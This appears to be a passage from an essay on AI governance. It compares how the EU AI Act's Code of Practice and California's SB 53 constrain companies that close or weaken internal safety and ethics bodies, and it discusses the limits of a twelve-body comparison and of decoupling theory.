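The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, and signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

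The Code covers governance in much more detail than SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to define who is responsible for risk at every level. They can do this by giving oversight to a board committee or a suitable independent body, and by having an executive who does not run research or products monitor the risks. The company must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, a requirement that could have helped the Superalignment team. The chapter also lists not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

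Signatories must record what changed and why each time they update their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted version within five business days. If the framework assigned oversight to a committee that the company then abolished, the AI Office should find out quickly. The public might not, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

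Together, the California and EU rules make it harder for a company to close a named body quietly, but they do little to discourage it from closing one openly. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is stricter because it requires OpenAI to give notice before a material change to the safety committee's authority, whereas SB 53 allows a company to make the change first and explain it up to 30 days later.

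### How far to trust the comparison

Twelve bodies are too few to separate the effects of seven features, especially as eight of the twelve belonged to Google and DeepMind, OpenAI or Twitter. The Oversight Board is also the only body in the table with a large protected fund, a right to a public reply and a long record of influence. Any of these features might explain the others, or Meta might have found the board useful. Without the board, there would be little evidence that protected money or independence from the company helps a body to change anything.

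The selection is also skewed, because failures attract more reporters than successes do. It may omit effective bodies that drew no attention and useless ones that companies have not closed. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), another comparison of companies, similarly finds that ethics structures can exist without authority over the work, and that companies weaken them gradually instead of rejecting them. But it draws on public statements, governance documents and investigative reports, as does much of the evidence here, so its agreement is only slightly reassuring.

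Decoupling theory is hard to test because it can fit opposite outcomes. An idle body counts as ceremonial, a closed one as no longer providing legitimacy, and one that changes a product as a case of recoupling. To test the theory, a researcher has to say in advance which outcome to expect and why. It would be strong evidence against the theory if companies regularly kept bodies that delayed profitable products when no law, contract or outside audience required them to. None of the twelve bodies clearly fits that description.
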